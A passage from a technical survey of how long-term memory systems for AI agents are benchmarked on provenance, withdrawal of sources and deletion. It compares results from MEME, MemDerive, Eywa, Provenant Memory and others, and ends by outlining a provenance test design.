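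The most relevant measure for standing is false memory resistance. In some conversations, the assistant mentions something false about the user, and the user doesn't confirm it. A system passes if it ignores the remark. The results suggest that the measure mostly reflects how much a system stores.

| System and version | Reference memories extracted | False remarks ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, shorter histories | 42.9% | 56.8% |
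| Mem0, longer histories | 3.2% | 87.7% |
| Memobase, shorter histories | 14.6% | 80.8% |
| MemOS, shorter histories | 74.1% | 44.9% |
| MemOS, longer histories | 81.9% | 28.9% |

The longer histories add irrelevant dialogue to the same conversations. Mem0's resistance improved on these histories while it extracted almost nothing. The measure also gives no credit for keeping the remark with its source, as in "the assistant suggested this, but the user never confirmed it". AuthMem-Bench is better suited to detecting a loss of standing because it distinguishes omitting a claim from keeping it with its source.

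### When a change should reach other facts

MEME comes closest to testing withdrawal. Each history comes from a graph of facts and the rules that connect them, with invented names so that models can't rely on their training. In Cascade questions, a rule determines what should change. For example, the user says they will switch to a medicine called Thrynexol if they develop high blood pressure. Later they mention the diagnosis, and the system has to work out which medicine they now take. In Absence questions, an earlier fact changes but no rule gives a new value for the fact that depends on it, so the correct answer is that the dependent fact is uncertain.

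A third task, Deletion, checks whether a system stops reporting a fact after the user asks it to. For all three tasks, a system gets credit only if it also answered correctly before the change. Otherwise, a memory that had never stored the user's hobby would pass Deletion by not mentioning it.

Jung and colleagues tested six memory systems with the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini. They also gave that model the whole history without any memory system.

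| System | Exact recall | Sequence of past values | Deletion | Cascade | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 100% | 69% | 45% | 3% | 3% |
| Search by meaning over the raw text | 96% | 46% | 17% | 4% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 67% | 43% | 21% | 3% | 0% |
| MD-flat, one text file that a model edits | 94% | 77% | 25% | 5% | 6% |
| Average of the six memory systems | 62% | 35% | 17% | 3% | 2% |

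These results show that a system with good recall can still fail to follow the consequences of a change, but they don't show that the systems had lost the derivation history. The model scored 3% even with the whole history in the prompt. In one example that the researchers traced, Mem0 and the search by meaning both retrieved the change, but the answering model still reported the old value. In a test on 20 histories, the search by meaning rose to 34% on Cascade and 42% on Absence when the model was told to find the rule, check whether its condition had changed and then answer, so the model had previously failed to use history that was available.

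Scores this close to zero also leave little room to detect further loss. Removing every remaining source link from Mem0 could lower its Cascade score by at most three points. A benchmark is more useful for detecting damage when an intact system scores well on it.

Only one configuration did much better. When Claude Opus 4.7 managed the text file in MD-flat, Cascade rose to 32% and Absence to 60%, at about 23 times the cost (an earlier abstract by Jung and colleagues put it at about 70 times). The model had written down which fact each conditional entry depended on. When that fact changed, the model looked for the entries that depended on it and wrote in the new values. The same model didn't help Mem0 or Graphiti, Zep's underlying software, because they broke the text into separate facts and lost the conditional wording.

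This is some of the best evidence that recording dependencies can improve answers. But MEME scores only the new value, not the record that led to it. If MD-flat had updated the medicine and then deleted the note explaining why, it would have received the same score, and the missing note would have mattered only at the next change. With Opus 4.7, the system's score for listing a fact's past values also fell from 70% to 20% on the same 20 histories. Overwriting old values may be part of the reason.

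None of MEME's tasks covers a claim that should be kept after losing one source because another still supports it. The Lisbon hall claim becomes such a case when the colleague takes back the guess. A memory system could therefore do well on MEME while discarding every claim that loses one of several alternative sources.

### A benchmark with exact derivations

Gao and colleagues designed MemDerive to fill much of this gap. They write each history as formal facts and rules, from which a program calculates the correct answer and records every intermediate result and the answer's minimal witnesses. They then turn the history into ordinary language.

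One example question is how many of an employee's 2026 business trips are outside her home country. The history has eleven entries, including hotel bookings, the locations of cities and a travel record that lists all her trips. In July, she cancels a hotel abroad and books one in her home country. The message about this change mentions neither her home country nor the number of trips abroad, but it reduces the answer from three to two. The answer has one minimal witness, which contains nine of the eleven entries and excludes the cancelled booking and a chat remark that she is abroad more than at her desk.

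Until the travel record arrives, the right answer is "unknown". Three foreign trips are already visible, but she may have made others. LongMemEval's false-premise questions don't test whether an agent can tell some evidence from enough evidence.

The full benchmark has 4,692 entries and 1,503 questions. The four memory systems that Gao and colleagues tested answered between 30.4% and 48.3% of the questions correctly, while a simple keyword search over the raw entries reached 58.3%. The same answering model reached 96.0% when its prompt contained only the supporting entries. On LongMemEval, however, one of the memory systems beat the keyword search by 84.0% to 78.6%. A memory system that beats keyword search on an established benchmark may therefore not beat it on questions about conclusions that no single message states.

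MemDerive repeats some questions as new entries arrive. The memory systems it tested updated 82.4% of the affected answers when a new entry stated the new value, but 41.1% when it could only be inferred from other facts. They kept between 91% and 93% of the answers that should have stayed the same, so a test with mostly unchanged answers would have made them look reliable.

The researchers also asked the system about each intermediate result separately. In most failures, it could answer the smaller question but hadn't retrieved that information for the main one. The system lacked a way to connect the facts in its memory. Gao and colleagues recommend storing the dependencies of each derived result, as databases do to keep calculated tables up to date.

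MemDerive is the only benchmark in the table that scores citations against the witnesses. But it treats each system as a black box that answers questions, so a system that stores claims without their sources could search the raw log after receiving a question and still cite the right entries. MemDerive also can't check whether sources survive when two claims merge.

### High scores without sources

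Published scores offer a rough check of the same-answer argument. *Agent Zero Memory* collects its competitors' best publicly reported results and describes what each system keeps of its sources.

| System | What it keeps of its sources | LongMemEval | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Zero Memory | Origin, time and a link to the evidence | 95.60% | 93.60% |
| Mastra | Nothing after it rewrites its log | 94.87% | – |
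| Mem0 | Links that disappear when a fact changes | – | 92.50% |
| ByteRover 2.0 | A record for each entry | – | 92.20% |
| Hindsight | A link from each fact to its source | 91.40% | 89.60% |
| EmergenceMem | The original messages | 86.00% | – |
| Supermemory | The chunk of source text | 85.20% | – |
| Memobase | Nothing, as it deletes its sources | – | 75.80% |
| Zep | Links to the original episodes | 71.20% | 75.10% |

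In Mastra, one model condenses new messages into a dated list of observations, which always stays in the prompt. When the list grows too long, another model rewrites it and deletes observations that no longer hold. According to *Agent Zero Memory*, nothing then connects a surviving observation to its source. Yet Mastra scores higher on LongMemEval than four systems that keep their sources or links to them. On LoCoMo, Memobase scores slightly higher than Zep.

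If this description of Mastra is right, it shows that a high LongMemEval score doesn't guarantee provenance. However, the description comes from a competitor. Mastra also keeps the dates of its observations, the part of their history that LongMemEval's questions about time require.

The comparison can't show how much provenance contributes to accuracy, because the systems differ in almost everything else. Agent Zero Memory leads Mastra by 0.73 points, or fewer than four questions out of 500, a gap chance alone could easily produce. The two scores may also have been calculated differently. No whole number of correct answers out of 500 gives 94.87%, since 474 gives 94.8% and 475 gives 95.0%, so that figure may be an average over question types.

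Changing the language model can shift a score by more than the gap between memory systems. Agent Zero Memory scored between 92.2% and 95.6% on LongMemEval with eight different models and the same memory, and it trailed Mastra with six of them. Its paper takes this narrow range as a sign that the memory determines quality more than the model does. On LoCoMo, however, the range was much wider, from 81.1% to 93.6%. *Memanto* (2026) cites analyses suggesting that benchmark scores increasingly reflect the model's reasoning rather than the memory's design.

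Scores for the same system can also differ widely between laboratories. *Agent Zero Memory* lists Mem0 at 92.5% on LoCoMo, but Li and colleagues measured an average of 57.2% with GPT-4o. They included the misleading questions, which many comparisons leave out, but that can't explain the whole gap because Mem0 reached only 80.2% even in its best category. The version of Mem0, the answering model and the grading may all have contributed.

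A controlled comparison would run one system with and without its source records, using the same model and grader. *Agent Zero Memory* doesn't include this experiment. Instead, the paper removes parts of the search, leaving either search by meaning or search by exact words. It reports that each reduced version still beats the best competitor, but these versions score 93.4% to 94.0%, below Mastra's 94.87%.

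### What existing data could still test

Many of these benchmarks already contain information that a provenance test needs, and researchers have begun to reuse it. Liu and Zhao audited stored claims from LoCoMo and HaluMem conversations. Gao and colleagues added new questions to histories from LoCoMo and LongMemEval and used them to test memories that the systems had already built. In one LoCoMo history, the original question asks which futuristic game a man named Nate played. The new one asks what he could play to relax away from competitive gaming. Answering it requires taking the games he has played and excluding those he has played in tournaments.

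With the same stored memories, Mem0's accuracy fell from 86.7% on the original questions to 33.3% on the new ones. Cognee, another memory system, fell from 60.0% to 16.7%. Given the whole history, the answering model still reached 86.7%. The percentages all fit a sample of 30 questions, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain, but they are large enough to show that new questions can expose weaknesses in old data.

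The simplest addition would be to ask, after each answer, which messages support it. LongMemEval's labels could serve as the answer key. The labels in LongMemEval-V2 could support a further test, because they cover every task record in the main history that contains an answer. Where either of two records is enough to support an answer, a tester could withdraw one and check that the system still gives the answer, then withdraw both and check that it declines to answer. This would test coverage, which most of the published scores don't measure.

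Memora could provide withdrawals from its existing histories. Its simulator saves the full state of the user's information before and after each session, including every update and deletion. *TRACE* has already used 137 Memora questions in a different test, in which an agent misses part of the conversation and must catch up when it returns. That test hid the evidence labels from the agents and used them only to build cases and grade answers. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) lists the information attached to each MEME question, such as the facts involved, the number of steps between them and whether the question comes before or after the change. A tester could use this information to ask which earlier change made an answer uncertain.

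HaluMem links every answer to the reference memories that support it and keeps the facts that an update replaced. An evaluator could compare those links with the system's own record, but only if the system exposes that record, which some products don't do.

The older data sets contain few hard cases, meaning questions that combine evidence from three or more sessions. According to Uddin and colleagues, 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's need evidence from at most two sessions, which leaves about 75 LongMemEval questions that need more. The data sets also label evidence for each question rather than for each stored claim, so the labels can't be used to check the sources of a claim that no question covers.

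Adding withdrawals can create mistakes in the answer key. If a tester inserts a message in which a user takes back a statement, the answer should stay the same if another session still supports that fact. MEME had a similar problem despite its formal graph. In ten Absence questions, the conversations also stated the replacement value, so the reference answer, "uncertain", was wrong. Jung and colleagues later excluded those questions.

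Finally, a system that still has the log can search it for a source after receiving the question. To find out whether the memory itself had kept the source, the tester would have to repeat the questions after removing the system's access to the log, or read the stored record directly.

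## How have memory systems that keep derivation records been tested?

Several memory systems from 2026 record where their stored claims came from. Their developers have mostly tested them on the usual long-memory benchmarks, which score answers. The records make a much bigger difference in tests where a stored value turns out to be wrong or a user wants something deleted.

### Evidence first, then claims

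Joshi (2026), in *Eywa*, describes a memory system of the same name that saves the source text before deriving anything from it. Later steps can't edit this text. A program without a language model marks the names, dates, amounts and similar details in each message. A language model then proposes facts, and Eywa accepts a fact only if it passes four checks:

- Its wording overlaps enough with the source text.
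- Any exact value, such as a date or an amount, matches the source.
- Its subject appears in the source or is already known to the system.
- It keeps any negation or doubt.

Eywa links each accepted fact to its source. It can later revise the fact or mark it as superseded without changing the source text. When asked a question, Eywa searches by meaning, keyword, date and entity without calling a model, then passes the best matches to the model that answers.

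In the Lisbon example, the second check should reject "the hall holds 150", and the fourth should stop the colleague's "I think about 100 will come" from becoming a firm number. The checks are better suited to stated facts than to conclusions such as "the hall is large enough", which shares little wording with its sources. That conclusion also needs more than one source, but the paper's formal description links each fact to only one.

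Joshi gives few figures on how well the checks work. In a small audit, Eywa rejected 11 of 132 proposed facts, mostly because the wording overlapped too little or the model had invented a value. The audit counted rejections, so it doesn't show how many of the other 121 facts had full support. The check on exact values rarely applies to everyday conversation, since only 59 of the 2,541 facts Eywa stored in its main LoCoMo run contained such a value.

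Eywa's main results are answer scores: 90.19% on LoCoMo without the misleading questions, 88.2% on LongMemEval, and 81.45% on a 700-question test called BEAM. Joshi presents BEAM as new, although its ten categories match those of the existing benchmark. As with Agent Zero Memory, no run compares the system with a version that lacks source links. Joshi acknowledges this, and also that the tests don't isolate how Eywa handles revisions or check that a deletion reaches every copy.

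The records of each run helped explain wrong answers. Of 59 failures on LongMemEval, the search missed a stored fact in 27 and dropped one before it reached the prompt in 12. In another 12, Eywa had never extracted the fact. Seven questions required combining several memories, and in one case the model did not use the evidence it had. A developer who saw only the 88.2% score would not know whether to improve how Eywa writes memories or how it searches them. Joshi claims only that provenance can establish that a source supports a fact, not that the source is true.

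### Only supported claims count as facts

A search can return a passage that mentions the right topic without establishing anything about it. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MemIR, a system designed to stop agents from treating such passages as facts. MemIR gives every record a type. Spans contain the original words, cues (such as names, dates and topics) help the search, and claims state facts. Every cue and claim must link to at least one span.

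MemIR searches spans, cues and claims, but only claims can reach the answering model as facts. If the search finds a span or a cue, MemIR follows its links to the associated claims, and discards the match if there are none. It then bundles each claim with its spans and cues. A model selects a few bundles and marks each as direct or supporting evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the search finds both a plan for 3 p.m. and a later change to 4 p.m. The model selects the change as direct evidence and keeps the old time only as background.

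MemIR averaged 48.26 on the shortest version of BEAM, compared with 40.68 for the next best system. On LoCoMo with GPT-4.1 mini, it scored highest on questions about single facts (89.5%) and dates (84.6%). But on questions that combine several facts, it scored 70.2%, while another memory system, NEMORI, scored 74.8%. Jin and colleagues explain that MemIR organises the evidence but leaves the reasoning across claims to the answering model.

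They also removed parts of the design one at a time, such as the claims or the rule that matches must pass through them, and the answers got worse. This is better evidence for the design than an overall score, but it still measures only the answers. Requiring a span for every claim ensures that each claim has some source, even if that source isn't enough to support it.

### Keeping sources when memories merge

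In *From Lossy to Verified*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present TierMem, a system that answers from short summaries, each linked to the pages of the raw log behind it. A small model decides whether the summaries are sufficient. If they aren't, TierMem reads the linked pages first and searches the rest of the log only if necessary. It can then save what it found as a new summary or merge it into an existing one, and the resulting summary keeps its links to the pages.

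TierMem answered 85.1% of LoCoMo's questions correctly, compared with 87.3% when it always read the raw log, and used 54.1% fewer input tokens. The reduction is about 46% if we include the input of the small model that decides whether to read the raw log.

Zhu and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments that isolate the effect of source links. Without the links, TierMem had to search the whole log by keyword whenever the summaries were insufficient. Overall accuracy fell from 85.1% to 83.6%, and accuracy on the questions that needed the log fell from 81.7% to 77.5%. The experiment measures how much the links help the search, which a link can do even if it leads to more of the log than necessary.

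The merge rule remains largely untested. The researchers switched off saving for the main comparison. In a separate test, they asked the same questions three times and let TierMem save its findings between rounds. The number of questions it answered from summaries alone rose from 932 to 1,224 of 1,540, with no real change in accuracy. The test didn't measure whether merged summaries still had the right links.

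Another way to protect sources is to keep records separate instead of merging them. *Remembering Through Change* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for agents that work with images. The system stores each mention of an object as its own record and groups the mentions that seem to refer to the same object, so a mistaken grouping leaves the original mentions intact. When the system summarises how an object changed, it must cite a fact for every value. For example, if the planned colour of a wall changes from sage green to terracotta, the summary cites a separate source for each colour.

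Adding links from these histories to their supporting facts raised the average answer score from 71.72 to 73.28. This gain is similar to TierMem's, so source links seem to help a little on ordinary questions.

### A memory that keeps replaced values

In *Memory of Memory*, Qin and Lu (2026) designed Provenant Memory to keep old values and restore them if necessary. Suppose a client's budget is $30,000 and a message raises it to $50,000. A week later, the client says the increase was a mistake, without repeating the old figure. A memory that overwrites old values has lost the $30,000. A plain log still contains it but doesn't record that the $50,000 replaced it.

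Provenant Memory has a language model extract each fact as a name and a value, such as "client budget: $30,000". It then checks whether the fact is already stored under another name by comparing embeddings and asking the model whether the two names mean the same thing. Finally, the model chooses one of six operations.

| Operation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accept | The new value becomes current, and the old one stays in memory as superseded |
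| Reject | The new value becomes current, and the old one stays in memory as wrong |
| Contest | Both values stay, flagged as a conflict |
| Resolve | One of the conflicting values becomes current |
| Revoke | The current value loses its status, and the one before it becomes current again |
| No change | The message counts as further support for the current value |

The results form a graph that links each value to its source messages and to the value it replaced. An agent normally sees only the current value but can request the history.

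Provenant Memory reached 52.6% accuracy on the full set of 500 LongMemEval questions, compared with 50.8% for the best competitor, HippoRAG-v2, which searches a graph built from the text. The difference is within noise (95% interval −2.8 to +6.4 points). Both scores are low by current standards because every system tested used a small 4-billion-parameter model.

Qin and Lu emphasise a different result, the share of questions about changed facts that an agent answers with the old value. This share was 19.4% with MemoryOS, a system that retrieves whole sessions, and 10.9% with Provenant Memory. The 10.9% is 6 of 55 questions, but 19.4% doesn't correspond to any whole number out of 55, so the two systems may not have been scored on exactly the same questions.

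The graph probably contributed little to this improvement. Provenant Memory's basic search gave stale answers in 23.6% of cases, more than MemoryOS. The rate fell to 10.9% only when the system also dropped the older of any two retrieved messages that gave different values for the same thing. The paper's main text attributes the improvement to the graph, but according to its appendix, a model compares the messages when the question arrives, and their dates determine which one to drop. Any system that keeps dated messages could do this. When the agent answered only from the values that the graph listed as current, 33.3% of its answers were stale, because the small model that extracted those values had missed updates that users mentioned in passing. A larger extraction model reduced this to 20.4%.

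Pruning also removed evidence that the agent needed. Accuracy on the questions about changed facts fell from 69.2% to 65.4%. On questions that require adding things up, such as how many films someone has watched, it fell from 29.3% to 15.2%, because separate events looked like updates to a single value.

### Recovering from a mistaken update

The retained history matters much more after a mistake. Qin and Lu tested this with 140 cases from a simulated household. One message gives an object's location, and a second wrongly reports that the object has moved. A third retracts the second without repeating the original location. The agent must then say where the object is.

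They also tested objects that moved several times, and objects with two conflicting reports that a later check settled. The table shows the share of correct answers. For retractions, it covers only cases where the memory had accepted the mistaken update.

| Test | Provenant Memory | Same system, but overwriting | Search over the raw log | Graphiti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction straight after the mistake | 100% | 0% | 97.9% | 0% |
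| Retraction after 32 other events | 100% | 0% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Location after eight moves | 100% | – | 25.0% | – |
| Conflicting reports, after the check | 97.9% | – | 57.1% | 39.3% |

Before the retraction, both versions of Provenant Memory present the mistaken location as current, so they lead to the same answer. After the retraction, the right answer is the value that the update replaced. The overwriting version no longer has that value, so its 0% score follows from its design. Most LongMemEval questions don't depend on a replaced value, so keeping replaced values helps little on that benchmark.

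A system can keep an old value and still fail to restore it. Graphiti still had the original location in every case but never recovered it, because it has no operation that makes a replaced value current again. The raw log did much better, since the answering model could read all three messages and work out the answer. After eight moves, the log's search still found nearly all the right messages but returned them in order of similarity, so the model often chose an earlier location. When the researchers put the messages in the right order, accuracy rose from 25.0% to 94.3%.

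The 0% result for overwriting comes from a modified version of Provenant Memory, so it doesn't show how often commercial products fail. Mem0 accepted the mistaken update in only 12 of the 140 cases, and in 11 of those it still stored the original location in another memory. The test messages also followed fixed templates, which are much easier to process than conversation.

Recovery covers only part of the withdrawal property, because Provenant Memory restores earlier values of a fact but doesn't link conclusions to the facts they depend on. If the Lisbon venue withdrew a correction to its capacity, the system could restore the earlier figure of 120, but it would have no link to follow to recheck whether the hall is large enough.

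### What deletion leaves behind

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can still reveal information that a user has asked it to forget. They planted random codes in conversations, then deleted them in several ways. One memory stored the raw messages, while others stored key facts or one-sentence summaries that a model wrote from those messages.

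Their measure, the Forgetting Residue Score, is the share of codes that the agent repeats word for word after deletion. The researchers ask for each code directly, ask what the agent remembers about the user, and try a fake debugging instruction. They calculate the score separately for raw text and for summaries and report the higher of the two. If the score is 0% for raw text and 21% for summaries, they report 21%. An average would make the deletion look more successful than it was.

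These are the results with the model Gemma 3 12B:

| What the system deletes | Memory of raw messages | Memory of key facts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 21% |
| The code in the raw text only | 0% | 21% |
| The code in the raw text and in everything derived from it | 0% | 0% |

Summarising alone left out most of the codes, which is why the second column starts at 21%. But deleting the raw text did not remove the codes that had reached the summaries. The results were similar with one-sentence summaries (19%) and with GPT-4o mini (22%).

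Rewriting the summaries from cleaned text, removing the code from every layer, and replacing it with a redaction mark each reduced the score to zero. The experiment covered only 50 conversations, and random codes are unusually easy to find and remove. A search for the exact words of a medical message would miss a summary that described the illness in different words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their word-for-word scoring can't detect such paraphrases either.

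A system that records which summaries used a message can rewrite those summaries without searching for particular words. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AfterDeleteBench* with pairs of agents. One agent saw a secret and then deleted the message containing it, while the other never saw the secret. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* uses a model without any memory as a similar reference point for the best possible deletion.

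A single question recovered the secret from about two-thirds of the agents that had deleted it, and from none of the others. The summaries in this test copied the messages word for word, so a copy of the secret always survived. The rate measures how often the agent revealed that copy in the required format, not how often real summaries retain a secret. In another experiment, memory contained only the three parts of a code, in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. Three models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases, although a search for the complete code would have found nothing.

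When Saleh and colleagues removed or rebuilt every summary whose recorded sources included the deleted message, no secret could be recovered. But their benchmark guarantees complete source records, and a real system would miss any summary whose record omitted that message. Source records can also be falsified, and protecting them from tampering is a separate task from checking that the recorded sources support a claim.

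Some systems have no proper way to delete information. According to *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, A-MEM can overwrite a note but can't remove it. It therefore handled nearly all requests to replace information but kept most of what users asked it to delete. Other systems can remove only the notes that their search finds.

### What the history costs

Provenant Memory needs little storage. For an average LongMemEval history of about 48 sessions, the facts took up roughly 0.6 megabytes and their embeddings 2.8 megabytes. Extracting the facts took one model call per session and about 157,000 tokens in total. Reading stored facts instead of messages saves about 2,300 tokens per question, so the savings offset the extraction after roughly 70 questions. Someone who uses an assistant every day would soon ask that many, but LongMemEval asks only one question per history.

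Jin and colleagues note that MemIR takes more resources to build because it writes several types of record. Eywa also uses a model to write facts, but its search doesn't use one and takes about 0.2 seconds.

A memory with a full history also holds more personal data, which is a more serious drawback. It may keep a former address, a diagnosis that was later corrected, or a remark the user has taken back. Qin and Lu warn that marking a value as superseded doesn't erase it, and that a deletion for privacy must also remove its embeddings and anything derived from it. Even Eywa's source text, which is otherwise unchangeable, has to be deletable when a user asks. Copies may also remain in logs and backups, where Joshi hasn't yet tested deletion.

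Deletion can also make recovery impossible. If the client asks the agent to forget the message with the $30,000 budget and later retracts the $50,000 figure, the memory should have nothing to restore. A system therefore has to distinguish corrections from requests to forget, because it can keep the old value as history only after a correction.

The system should follow the links and rewrite or remove the affected claims before it erases the links. Otherwise it may leave behind copies that it can no longer trace.

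## How could a provenance test be built, and how could it mislead?

A provenance test needs an answer key that lists which messages support each claim, and in which combinations. Building the key from finished conversations is slow and error-prone, so it is better to write the derivations first and then the messages. ProvMark applied the same principle by testing recorders on activities its designers had chosen. The First Provenance Challenge had no key against which to judge its teams' answers. Several agent-memory benchmarks from 2026 also start from facts, and the procedure below combines parts of them.

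### The construction in six steps

1. Write a derivation graph. Give each source a date, an author and a standing. Give each conclusion a rule from which a program can calculate its value and its minimal witnesses.
2. Turn the sources into natural messages and documents, and mix in irrelevant ones.
3. Pass everything to the memory system in order, over several sessions, and save a copy of the memory after each session.
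4. Ask every system the same questions about where its claims came from.
5. Withdraw sources, starting from a saved copy each time, and repeat the questions.
6. Compare the records and answers with the graph, and score each property separately.

The graph for the Lisbon workshop contains five log entries, two conclusions and two rules: the hall must hold all the participants, and the costs must not exceed the budget. A full test would need many graphs of different shapes. Some conclusions should have interchangeable sources, some should need every source, and some should lose their support when a later message arrives.

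A memory system may never store "the hall is large enough" unless somebody asks whether it is, so the user should ask in an early session. The agent's reply then becomes part of the log, and the memory system could record that reply as the claim's source. The answer key must treat the reply as a derived claim and trace it back to the original messages, or the test would accept the agent's own conclusion as evidence for itself.

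The fixed questions for the hall claim could look like this:

| Question | Correct answer | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Which messages show that the hall is large enough? | The venue's email, with either the guess or the final count | Sufficiency |
| Would any other set of messages be enough? | Yes, the other pair | Coverage |
| Does the claim depend on the catering quote? | No | Minimality |
| How firm is the number of participants? | Firm, because of the final count | Standing |
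| Does the claim hold without the guess? Without the guess and the count? | Yes; no | Withdrawal |
| What else depends on the venue's email? | The claim that the workshop fits hall and budget | Withdrawal |

Gao and colleagues provide a way to score the cited messages in MemDerive, their benchmark with exact derivations:

precision = share of the cited messages that belong to some valid derivation

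recall = largest share of any one minimal witness that the citations cover

A system that cites e2 and e5 for the hall claim scores 1 on both precision and recall, and so does one that cites e2 and e3. Under MemDerive's combined score, a correct answer passes if precision and recall are both at least 0.5, which is too lenient for a provenance test. Citing only the venue's email passes, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, even though the email doesn't mention the number of participants. Citing all five log entries also passes, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 1. A provenance test should require a recall of 1, because a set of sources is sufficient only if it contains a complete witness.

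### A benchmark written from prior facts

The memory benchmark in Spencer (2026), *Ground Truth First*, starts with a program that generates a fictional user's life as a list of facts. Each fact has the dates between which it is true, a category for how quickly it tends to change, and a channel, which shows whether the user said it in a chat, sent it by email or received it by email from somebody else. A language model then writes a chat or an email for each event from the facts it must contain, and a checker confirms that they are all there. The questions and answers come from the list rather than from the generated messages.

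Spencer chose this order because answer keys taken from finished conversations contain mistakes. An outside audit that the paper cites found 99 errors serious enough to affect scores among 1,540 LoCoMo answers (6.4%).

As a further check, a model read the complete text and tried to answer 220 of the generated questions. Spencer removed the five it failed. For those five, the only evidence was an email from somebody else, such as a relative, and the model declined to state its contents as fact. The same caution protects an agent from planted falsehoods, so removing such questions from a benchmark also removes cases where a claim's standing matters.

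The benchmark has 383 questions. Of these, 275 concern 14 users with short histories, and 108 concern six users with nine-week histories. Spencer asked the 108 questions after three, six and nine weeks, with three runs each.

| System | Correct at week 3 | Correct at week 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Text summary with a size limit | 81.2% | 78.4% |
| Graph that stores other people's claims as claims | 75.9% | 90.4% |
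| Graph plus a summary | 80.2% | 93.2% |
| Whole history in the prompt | 82.4% | 88.9% |
| No memory | 16.0% | 16.7% |

The size-limited summary beat the graph at week 3 but was well behind by week 9, because it had dropped old material. Its accuracy on questions about the earliest weeks fell from 96.3% to 72.2%. A provenance test that covers only a few sessions could likewise fail to detect links that are lost in later rounds of consolidation.

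Spencer also planted 14 false or unconfirmed claims in emails from outsiders. The agent asserted none of them when it used the graph or the full transcript. It asserted two with the size-limited summary and two with the system that combined a graph with a summary. Spencer suggests that preserving the boundary between the user's words and other people's matters more than the format. Two failures out of 14 are too few to establish a difference between the systems.

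*Ground Truth First* scores answers, and none of its 15 question types asks for a source, so it can serve as a model for only the first three steps of a provenance test. MemDerive adds rules and witnesses, and MemShift, by Xu and colleagues, adds controlled changes to the sources.

### Controls and baselines

A provenance test should compare histories that differ in a single source. Xu and colleagues do this by splitting each simulated year into branches that share every other event. After they changed some of a person's definitions, 558 stored values needed updating across the checkpoints, but 336 of those would have needed updating anyway because of other events or the passage of time. Without the unchanged branch, a tester would have attributed all 558 updates to the new definitions.

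A provenance test that covers withdrawals should include three branches: never told, told and kept, and told and withdrawn. Saleh and colleagues compared pairs of agents, one that had deleted a secret and one that had never seen it, and point out that they had no third agent that had kept it. Their results therefore can't show what share of normally retrievable information survives deletion.

The same histories should also go through several simple systems:

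- A verbatim log with keyword search shows what an agent can achieve without any stored claims.
- A prompt that contains only the supporting messages shows how well the answering model could do with perfect retrieval.
- An overwriting memory, which keeps only the newest value and no sources, should fail the provenance questions. If it doesn't, the questions are too easy.
- An agent without memory reveals which answers can be guessed.

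It also helps to check that the test detects known faults. Xu and colleagues built a reference memory in which they could switch change detection and exact recalculation on and off, then checked that their measures showed the expected effects. For provenance, one could start with a perfect record and damage it in known ways, such as by deleting a fifth of the links or recording that a claim needs all of its sources when any one would be enough. If the scores don't reflect this damage, they can't reveal it in a real product either.

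Claims that a system never stored need a separate count. In the AuthMem-Bench results of Zhan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 turned 5.2% of the claims that came from someone other than the user into established facts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro turned 30.4%. GPT-5.5's rate was almost six times lower partly because it stored only 11.2% of these claims, while Gemini stored 39.4%. Among stored claims, the rates were 46% and 77%. A test should therefore report how many claims are missing, how many survive with a complete history and how many survive with a damaged one, and count only the last group as provenance loss.

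### Systems that show their records and systems that only answer

If a system exposes its memory, the tester can match each stored sentence to a conclusion in the graph and compare their sources directly. Programs can then check traceability, order and conservation after every session. If a system logs which claims it has invalidated, MemShift can score detection and repair separately. For other systems, it measures only how many answers are right after the change.

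If a system only answers questions, the tester has to infer the history from its answers. Gao and colleagues wrote 2,818 questions about the intermediate results behind their main questions. In the Lisbon example, such questions would ask directly for the hall's capacity, the number of participants and the rule that connects them. Some systems did worse on the rules. Mem0, for example, answered 90% of direct questions about facts but only 17% of those about rules.

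A correct answer may come from searching the log rather than from the memory, as with MemDerive's citations, so the tester should repeat the questions without log access if the system allows it. This approach can't test conservation.

Asking the test questions can also change the memory. In an experiment by Saleh and colleagues, 76 Qwen agents had revealed a deleted secret. In a fresh session, 64 of them repeated it when nothing had been written back to memory, and all 76 did when the revealed answer had been stored. Each question should therefore start from a saved copy of the memory.

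A mismatch between the answer format and the scoring program can hide results completely. With one set of instructions, Mistral and Phi-3 scored zero for revealing secrets, although their replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases. The instructions specified one data field for the answer, but the scoring program read another. When the fields matched, the models scored 72% and 75%. Testers should keep the raw replies and test the scoring program on answers they know to be right.

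### What an imperfect verifier does to the results

A memory will also contain claims that aren't in the graph, and an evaluator has to judge whether the log supports them. If the evaluator is a language model, its mistakes can hide large differences between systems.

Let u be the true share of unsupported claims, a the share of unsupported claims that the verifier rejects, and b the share of supported claims that it wrongly rejects. The share of all claims it rejects is then

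r = a·u + b·(1 − u)

In the audit by Liu and Zhao, Qwen, given a list of each claim's obligations, rejected 23.1% of unsupported claims and 9.3% of supported ones. If 20% of one system's claims were unsupported and 10% of another's, Qwen would reject 12.1% of the worse system's claims (0.231 × 0.20 + 0.093 × 0.80) and 10.7% of the better system's. The systems would differ by 10 percentage points in unsupported claims but by only 1.4 in rejected claims.

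The usual formula for the number of claims needed from each system is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). With the unrounded rejection rates, n is about 8,300, compared with about 200 if the labels were perfect.

| Verifier | Rejects unsupported | Rejects supported | True 20% and 10% appear as | Claims needed per system |
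|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with obligations | 23.1% | 9.3% | 12.1% and 10.7% | 8,300 |
| Gemma with obligations | 41.0% | 6.1% | 13.1% and 9.6% | 1,300 |
| Invented better verifier | 90% | 5% | 22.0% and 13.5% | 310 |
| Perfect labels | 100% | 0% | 20% and 10% | 200 |

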